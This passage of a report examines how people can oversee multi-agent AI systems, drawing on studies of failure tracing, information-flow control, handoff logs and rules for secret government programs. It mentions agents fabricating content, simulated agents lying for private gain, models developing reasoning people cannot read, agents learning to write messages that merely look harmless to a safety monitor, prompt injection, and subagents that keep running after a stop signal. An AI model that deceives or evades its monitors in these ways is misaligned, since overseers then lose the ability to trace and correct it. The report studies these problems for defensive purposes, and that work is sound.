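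The Critic is deliberately denied access to the sources, because a reviewer who has read them may fill a gap in the argument from memory without noticing it. The Critic has no function for opening the sources, so no instruction can make it read them, whereas human peer reviewers can break the rules on anonymity.

Waites ran the system on 474 writing tasks, and it completed 69 percent of them. The Corroborator reviewed 733 documents and classed 52 percent as fabricated, meaning that at least one claim in each had no support in the sources. Among the 98 projects with enough scores to compare, quality rose by an average of 79 percent from the first draft to the final one. Projects took 4.3 rounds on average.

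None of this establishes that the compartments helped, because Waites had no control group. A useful comparison would have been the same system with a Critic that could read the sources. The other figures are also less impressive than they look:

- Nobody independently checked the Corroborator's verdicts. Waites takes the near-even split between fabricated and supported drafts as a sign of genuine quality control, but a coin toss would also split them evenly.
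- The quality scores came from the Critic, and the system normally kept revising until the Critic gave a draft at least 85 out of 100. Any project that started below 85 and reached that mark had to show an improvement.
- Averaging percentages makes the gains look larger. In one project the score rose from 28 to 92, which is 64 points but 229 percent. The average gain was about 25 points.

The system also wrote the paper about itself, under Waites's direction, and every agent ran on a Claude 4.5 model.

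One case from Waites's system is more informative than the averages. The system had to summarize a body of research, but its only source was a list of search results with titles, authors and snippets. The Composer first invented themes, and the Corroborator rejected the draft. A later version listed only what the source contained, and the Critic gave it a score of 28 because it was not the summary requested. The Composer then refused to invent anything and offered four alternatives, which scored 85. Under this arrangement, honesty produced a better result than fabrication. But the system was helping to write a paper about institutional design at the time and had read the theory, so the structure may not be the only reason it refused. Waites mentions an earlier case in which an agent without access to the theory moved toward refusal in a similar way.

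A person set the tasks and reviewed the results throughout. Waites did not measure how much of the agents' work that person understood.

### When does it help to control what agents see?

*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) reports the kind of controlled comparison that Waites did not run. In one test, 16 clue cards together identified which of 12 possible answers was right. Small Llama models each saw a few of the cards and copied them into a shared table. Each entry was checked against its card before it was added. Another model then answered from the table.

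When three agents saw two cards each, the group solved 26 percent of the puzzles. With four cards each, it solved 96 percent, and when four agents covered all 16 cards, it solved all the puzzles. The group beat a much larger Llama model working without the table by 58 percentage points. Dividing the information did no harm in this experiment once every piece was in a checked, shared record.

Han planted a report that had the right format but misstated its card. Comparing reports with the original cards gave accuracy 50 points higher than checking only their format. This supports Waites's decision to let the Corroborator see the sources, but it doesn't show whether the Critic should be kept from them.

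Han also simulated agents that could lie for private gain. Auditing 10 percent of their reports raised the group's accuracy from about 27 to 54 percent. If an audit could not show whether a report was false, punishment of any severity made no difference. But Han had programmed the lying, and when Llama and Mistral models did the reporting instead, they were honest in all 2,400 decisions.

Stronger models may not need such rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from them in three small tests because it could work out the same information from the raw records, while DeepSeek V3.2 still gained a lot.

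Letting agents see more of one another can make a group do worse. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small Qwen model play six kinds of game, 1,080 times in all. The agents could not exchange messages, and the researchers controlled whose past choices each agent could see.

In one game, each agent decides how many of its 20 tokens to put into a common pool. The pool grows fivefold and all ten agents share it equally. An agent therefore loses half a token for each one it contributes, while the group as a whole gains four. The group did best when agents could not see one another's choices, because agents that could see them tended to copy low contributions. In games where individual and group interests mostly agreed, more visibility helped or made little difference.

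The arrangement most like a set of compartments had two clusters, with many connections inside each and few between them. In the three games where interests conflicted, it was the worst of four arrangements with the same number of connections, and the group earned 13 to 33 percent less than under the best one. Ilami and Heydari think each cluster settled into bad habits with little correction from outside. They tested only one small model, so larger ones may behave differently.

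Han's experiments and these games measured how well the agents did, and neither tested a human overseer. Their results about what agents can see of one another don't carry over to what people can see of the agents. Ilami and Heydari could read every move in every game, even when the agents saw nothing of one another.

### Can anyone find where a failure began?

Studies of failed tasks come closest to directly measuring oversight illegibility, where people can read every step but can't reconstruct what the system did. In these studies, a reviewer gets the record and has to identify which agent caused the failure and at which step.

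*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. Twenty-two computer science students read the records, using AI-written summaries to navigate them, and looked for the earliest decisive error in each run that was still uncorrected at the end. In one run, an agent planning a trip treated the nightly price of a room as the price for two nights. Later checks corrected a different mistake in the budget but did not correct the room price.

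At least two students reviewed each of 294 runs. Pairs of students blamed the same agent 66 percent of the time but chose the same step only 40 percent of the time. In 38 percent of pairs, the two students chose steps that were more than 20 steps apart.

Two students who chose different steps can't both be right if each failure has a single origin. Suppose that every matching answer was correct, and that one student was right in every pair that disagreed. The share of correct answers would then be

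0.403 + (0.597 / 2) ≈ 0.70.

So at most about 70 percent of the answers in these pairs were correct, and the true figure could be much lower. But some failures may have no single origin. *DoVer* (2025), a paper on debugging agent systems, gives an example in which the log leaves it unclear who was to blame. Either way, an overseer faces much the same practical difficulty, because a second reviewer would often dispute the first one's answer.

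Two experts settled the disagreements, and Zhang and colleagues then tested AI models against the final answers. Their own method, which compares each suspicious step with the instructions before it, did best. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it found the exact step in 24 percent of the runs. It scored 30 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent with Kimi K3 on a sample of 200. It named the right agent about half the time with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but blaming the agent most often at fault in each type of task would have been right 40 percent of the time.

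Models do better on shorter logs. When researchers introduced the older Who&When benchmark in 2025, the best models found the right step less than 10 percent of the time, according to *DoVer*. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models. Claude Opus 5 found the step in 51 percent of logs averaging 9 steps and in 36 percent of logs averaging 29. Opus 4.8 found it in 39 percent of the longer logs. All the percentages for the longer logs fit a test set of just 28, so the two models probably differ by a single log.

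Models' internal activations may also contain information about errors that is missing from their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small open models. With one Qwen model, the classifier found the faulty step in 48 percent of the shorter logs, while the model's own answers were correct in at most 14 percent. The comparison somewhat favors the classifier because, unlike the model, it was trained on labeled failures.

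### What a reviewer needs to see

The older benchmark records what each agent wrote but leaves out much of what the agent was told. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that these gaps made at least 21 percent of the benchmark's failures impossible to trace reliably. They collected 220 new failures with complete records, including each agent's instructions and the messages it received. Then they hid parts of the records from an AI reviewer.

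| Study | Reviewer and records | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | AI reviewer, complete records | 66% | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues | AI reviewer, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Claude Opus 5, about 9 steps | 67% | 51% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Claude Opus 5, about 29 steps | 82% | 36% |
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the best method, about 156 steps | 51% | 24% |
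| Zhang and colleagues | Agreement between two students, long records | 66% | 40% |

The drop from 30 to 17 percent is the clearest experimental evidence that reviewers do worse when information is missing. Letting the reviewer rerun the system from a suspicious step raised the score only from 30 to 33 percent.

The newest tracing method scored much higher, but only on artificial failures. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognize the faulty step from its wording. It was right 91 percent of the time when researchers had planted the errors, but 27 percent of the time on Chen and colleagues' natural failures. The records with planted errors were much shorter, averaging about six entries rather than 27, and the program had far more of them to learn from. An owner who tests a monitoring tool on planted errors could therefore badly overestimate how well it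 will work.

### Is a divided system harder to trace than a single agent?

A single agent's long record may be just as hard to follow as a team's, so low scores on agent organizations don't show that division is to blame. Chen and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison, because two of their systems were teams of agents and the third, SWE-Agent, was a single agent that wrote software with various tools. The AI reviewer found the exact step in 31 percent of failures for each team and in 30 percent for SWE-Agent. It named the responsible component in 67 percent of the teams' failures and 64 percent of SWE-Agent's.

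So these results provide no evidence that dividing the work made failures harder to trace when the reviewer had complete records. The comparison is weak because SWE-Agent accounted for only 44 of the failures and worked on different tasks. A proper test would give the same tasks to a single agent and to a team, and have people trace the failures of both.

There is still little research on how people make sense of agent systems. *XAgen* (2025) interviewed 12 practitioners at a multinational organization, who found their logs hard to use. One, describing a system of three agents, asked which agent should get the credit for a particular task. *DiLLS* (2026) had people diagnose failures in agent systems, but had no correct answers to score their diagnoses against.

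In all the tracing tests, the reviewer also knows from the start that something went wrong, which an owner may first have to discover. The news program that recommended mostly fake articles would have looked like a success by its main business measure, views, with 4.1 million compared with 2.7 million for the single agent's version.

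## How can AI agents be isolated from one another and stay visible to their overseers?

A government compartment has one access list, which excludes engineers and senators who aren't on it as well as spies. An agent organization can have two lists, one for what each agent may read and one for what each person may read. A developer can then limit an agent to a single file without reducing what the owner can read. Software can also log every message as an agent sends it, and the agents don't need access to the log.

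A developer can limit what agents know about one another without limiting what people can see of them. Oversight suffers when the developer isolates the agents and also gives the owner only the short summary that the coordinating agent receives.

### Keeping data from an agent but not from a person

Information-flow control tracks where data came from and where it may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES. FIDES labels each piece of data with how trustworthy its source is and, if the developer wishes, who may read it. Ordinary software checks these labels before the agent does anything consequential, such as sending an email, and the language model's output cannot change the result.

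FIDES can also put a document into a variable, so the model planning the work sees only the variable's name. The model can pass the document to a tool without reading it. If the work requires a fact from the document, a second model with no tools extracts the fact in a fixed format. The full text stays in the software's memory, where a developer can let a person read it.

Labels can also shut an overseer out by accident. When an agent combines several sources, only people entitled to read all of them may read the result. If the permitted readers of three documents are {buyer, auditor}, {buyer, lawyer, auditor} and {buyer, lawyer}, only the buyer may read a summary of all three. If an auditor has a 95 percent chance of being on any one label, independently of the others, she can read a result drawn from 20 sources only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). A developer can prevent this by putting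 her on every label, so that she may read any combination.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks in which outsiders plant instructions in the material an agent reads. Attacks still worked when the researchers switched off the policy checks, so hiding data was not enough by itself. Under strict policies, FIDES completed 8 percent more tasks than a basic agent with one older OpenAI model and 16 percent more with another. But Costa and colleagues designed FIDES to stop outside attackers and did not test whether a supervisor could follow the agent's work.

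### Records that people can follow

Reid and colleagues propose several ways to make a divided system easier to follow. One is a standard form for every handoff, with fields for the objective, the sender, the receiver, the task and the relevant context. A reviewer can read the form without opening its attachments, and software can reject any form with an empty field. In their example of the misbooked trip to Sydney, a blank field for the departure airport would have stopped the booking. They also cite a study in which about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination, so the forms might prevent mistakes as well as record them.

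A form records only the reason the agent wrote down, which may not be the real reason it acted. Agents may also work more efficiently in compressed language that people can't read. Reid and colleagues cite the documentation for a recent model, Fable 5, which describes illegible reasoning after the developer optimized the model for performance. They advise against rewarding agents for how their messages score with a safety monitor, since that could train them to write messages that merely look harmless.

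Software can turn the forms into a graph, with a point for each agent and an arrow for each handoff. A reviewer who finds a strange payment can follow the arrows back to the request that led to it. The graph must include shared files, because the nonexistent contact list in the AI Village spread partly through a file. If the software had recorded who created that file and on what evidence, the other agents and the people watching could have seen that one agent had made up its contents.

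The graph is much less useful if nobody can tell the agents apart. Reid and colleagues recommend a lasting identity for each running copy of an agent, linked to a named employee who is responsible for its setup and behavior. An agent should not borrow an employee's password or share an account with other agents, because the log would point to the wrong person or nobody. Chan and colleagues suggest attaching an "agent card" to the identity. It could list the agent's goals, tools and permissions, and whether a person or another agent launched it.

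### Limits on the agents and on the reviewers' load

An owner who wants to stop a task has to stop every agent working on it. If each agent starts three others, down to the five levels that Claude Code allows, there will be 363 subagents. If each agent passes the stop signal to its own subagents, and each signal independently has a 1 percent chance of failing, an average of about 16 subagents will keep running. A controller that signaled every subagent directly would miss about four at the same failure rate, but it would need a complete list of subagents. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend time limits, which end leftover agents without any signal, and caps on how many agents can run at once.

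They also recommend a cap on how much work each reviewer gets. If the agents produce more than the reviewers can take on under that cap, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Automatic rules can clear small, reversible actions, so that people spend their time on the important ones. Reviewers also need the authority to stop an agent and undo its work, since otherwise they can't correct mistakes.

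A company can test whether its cap is low enough by planting known errors in the reviewer's queue. Reid and colleagues suggest comparing what reviewers catch at normal speed with what people find when they have plenty of time. Such tests need a fair number of errors, because a reviewer who catches 18 out of 20 might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent. The planted errors should also be as hard to spot as real ones.

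### What has been tested

The Gradient Institute offers these measures as options for companies and did not test them. Other research supports some of them, but mostly for a purpose other than human oversight.

| Safeguard | Closest evidence | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and hidden variables | FIDES stopped all the attacks in one benchmark | Using labels to keep reviewers informed |
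| Complete records of handoffs | An AI reviewer traced failures better with them than with only the agents' outputs | A standard form designed for human readers |
| Graph of handoffs | Programmers already trace requests through ordinary software this way | Showing that it helps people understand agents |
| Identities linked to a named person | Mature standards exist for managing identities inside a company | A widely trusted issuer of agent identities across companies |
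| Shutdown of all subagents, time limits | Standard engineering methods | Reliability in large agent organizations |
| Caps on review load, planted errors | Studies of fatigue and overtrust in people who supervise older automation | The right cap for people who supervise agents |
| Reconstruction of finished runs | Students who traced failures often disagreed about the faulty step | Reconstruction as a routine check |

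The better-tested measures control software. The others depend on what tired or hurried people notice, which is harder to measure and will vary from company to company. A company that adopts the second kind should test them on its own reviewers.

### How the safeguards compare with rules for secret programs

Intelligence agencies call their compartmented programs controlled access programs. After decades of trouble with compartments, Congress set reporting rules for these programs in 2022 and tightened them in 2024. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs* requires each agency to give the intelligence and appropriations committees and the four chamber leaders a yearly list of its active compartments and sub-compartments, along with those it ended during the year. An agency may not open a new one before notifying these committees and leaders, and it may not spend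 money on one created since December 2024 until it has notified them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community* (2022) adds that the director of national intelligence must validate each program at least once a year or end it. The Iran-Contra committees wanted a similar one-year limit on covert action findings, but Congress never enacted it.

| Rule for secret programs | Counterpart for AI agents | Where the match fails |
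|---|---|---|
| A yearly list of all compartments | A live register of running and finished agents | An agent may start others through an outside service |
| Notice before a compartment opens | Software that registers an agent before it can run | Agents start too quickly for anyone to consider each notice |
| Notice before a capability moves to another program | An approval check before an agent gets a new tool | Small changes may be too frequent for a person to approve |
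| Yearly validation or termination | A time limit on each agent | A new agent can continue the old one's task |
| A named control officer | A named employee for each agent | One employee may answer for thousands of agents |
| An inspector with guaranteed access | The owner's direct access to the logs | This gives outsiders no access |

Speed causes several of these mismatches. A committee can read about a new compartment and object before the work begins, but an owner can't do that for hundreds of subagents that each run for a minute. The owner can approve limits in advance, such as how many agents may run, what they may spend and which data they may open. Approving such limits is more like approving a budget than being notified of a particular program, and the owner still has to find out afterward what the agents did within them.

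Giving an agent an expiry date reduces the chance that it will run on unnoticed, but its log has to be kept after it ends. Chan and colleagues point out that harm may appear long after an agent has finished, and that investigators may have to combine its log with that of a later agent doing the same job. Claude Code deletes subagents' transcripts after 30 days by default, which would be too soon for many investigations.

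The inspection rule is the weakest of the political rules. An executive order allows the director of the Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, and at most one other employee of the office to see controlled access programs. For the most sensitive programs, agencies may limit access to the director, according to the Congressional Research Service. Two people can't examine much of what 18 intelligence organizations do, even if no one denies them access.

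The owner of an agent organization has much better access. But regulators and customers are inspecting the owner, so they need a legal or contractual right to the logs and a way to tell whether the owner has altered them.

Reid and colleagues propose a common log for systems that several companies share. The log would reveal tampering, and each company would sign the entries for its own agents. A signature shows that the company stood by an entry at the time, but it doesn't prove that the entry is true, and it can't reveal an action that the company never entered. An inspector would still have to compare the log with bank statements or a supplier's records, much as investigators of the Army's secret units worked from bank documents.

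### An illustrative purchasing process

In this invented example, a department asks for ten laptops with three years of support, for at most $12,000 in total. Company rules require a person to approve any order above $10,000. Five kinds of agent handle the purchase.

| Who | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | The full request | Quotes and supplier records |
| Quoting agent | The specification and suppliers' quotes | The budget ceiling |
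| Vetting agent | Supplier names and records | Prices |
| Selection agent | Quotes, vetting results and the ceiling | Who made the request |
| Ordering agent | The chosen supplier, price and delivery address | Losing quotes and the company's account number |
| Human reviewer | Every handoff, the graph and all the agents' logs | The account number, unless she gives a reason |

The isolation prevents the quoting agent from telling a supplier how much the company is willing to pay, and the selection agent from favoring a particular colleague's request. The ordering agent works with a placeholder for the account number, and separate software inserts the real number after checking that the payment is allowed. These restrictions don't hide the process from the reviewer.

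The intake form has room for only one item, so the intake agent fills in one form for the laptops and another for the support contract, and copies the $12,000 ceiling onto both. Each form goes to fresh copies of the other four agents. The laptops cost $9,400 and the support costs $2,900. Each order is below both the ceiling and the approval limit, so the agents place them without asking anyone. The company spends $12,300, which is over budget and should have required approval.

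Nine running copies took part, and their logs contain no false statements. A reviewer who opened either order by itself would find nothing wrong. On the graph, both orders lead back to the same request, so software that totaled orders by request would have held the later one for approval.

To test whether reviewers could discover this, the company gives the finished run to two employees who haven't seen it. One gets the nine logs separately, and the other gets the handoff forms and the graph. The run had 14 handoffs, seven for each item. Both employees answer ten questions, including how much the company spent and where someone could have stopped it. The scores are invented, but they use the measures that Reid and colleagues suggest.

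| Measure | Separate logs | Forms and graph |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Time needed | 55 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Handoffs missed | 5 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Reviewer's own guess at correct answers | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The employee with separate logs thinks he did much better than he did, so in real work he probably wouldn't ask for help. The employee with the graph did well but missed one handoff. If that handoff set the ceiling for the support contract, she may not have noticed that the agents applied the full $12,000 twice. The company should therefore decide beforehand which questions a reviewer has to get right, whatever the total score.

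The time each reconstruction takes limits how many purchases a company can check. If it makes 30 purchases a day and has two hours to review them, a reviewer who needs 20 minutes per purchase can reconstruct six, and one who needs 55 minutes can reconstruct two. A real comparison would also need many more reviewers and runs, because one of these two employees might be better at the job. The company would also need correct answers to score against, which are easy to write for an invented case but much harder to settle for a natural failure.

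### A complete log is worth stealing

The reviewer's log puts in one place all the information that the agents' access lists kept separate. A thief who breaks into it gets records from the whole business, not just the supplier records available through the vetting agent. The log may also reveal a great deal about employees and customers. Chan and colleagues warn that records of people's agents could amount to records of the people themselves, and that governments or companies might use them for unjustified surveillance.

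They suggest giving each overseer the least detail that the job requires. One person might see only totals, another might see records without names, and an investigator might get full records after showing a compelling need. In the purchasing case, the reviewer can do nearly everything without the account number. Someone outside the team under review should decide on requests for more detail, because otherwise the team controls its inspector's access, as Oliver North did.

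Encryption that protects the log from thieves can also prevent the overseer from reading it. Confidential computing runs software inside a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's operator can't read. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) treats a dishonest or compromised operator, such as a cloud company's employee, as the main threat. An overseer who relies on the operator's access to inspect the agents would be unable to inspect them either. The owner might also gain a new form of deniability, because he could truthfully say that he had no way to read the agents' work.

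A possible solution uses remote attestation, in which the hardware produces cryptographic evidence of which code is running inside the protected area. A developer could write that code to send the overseer a copy of every handoff, encrypted so that only she can read it. She could check the evidence before letting the agents use any passwords or sensitive data. She would then know that the reporting code was in place, but not whether the agents had behaved properly.

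This is harder for an agent organization than for one agent, because attestation usually lets one party check one protected program. If a coordinating agent has checked a specialist, and the specialist has checked a third agent, the owner can't automatically trust the third. Forough and colleagues call this one of the more basic unsolved problems in the field, and found less research on coordination between agents than on any other kind of system they surveyed. They also found no standard set of evidence that a company could give a regulator. The slowdown may be a smaller obstacle. Tests of one widely used Nvidia chip found a slowdown of 4 to 8 percent, although mostly for single models rather than groups of agents.

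### Who checks the summaries?

Reviewers will need AI tools to search and summarize the logs of a large agent organization. Reid and colleagues recommend such tools but warn that an AI judge may make the same mistakes as the agents it checks. They cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60 percent of the time. A summary by a different company's model is therefore safer than one by the model that did the work, but not fully independent.

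A summary can link each statement to the log entry that supports it, which makes false statements easier to catch, but the links can't reveal omissions. To find those, a reviewer has to choose important handoffs at random from the log and look for them in the summary. If the summary omits 5 percent of these handoffs, a check of 20 will find at least one omission about 64 percent of the time, and a check of 60 about 95 percent.
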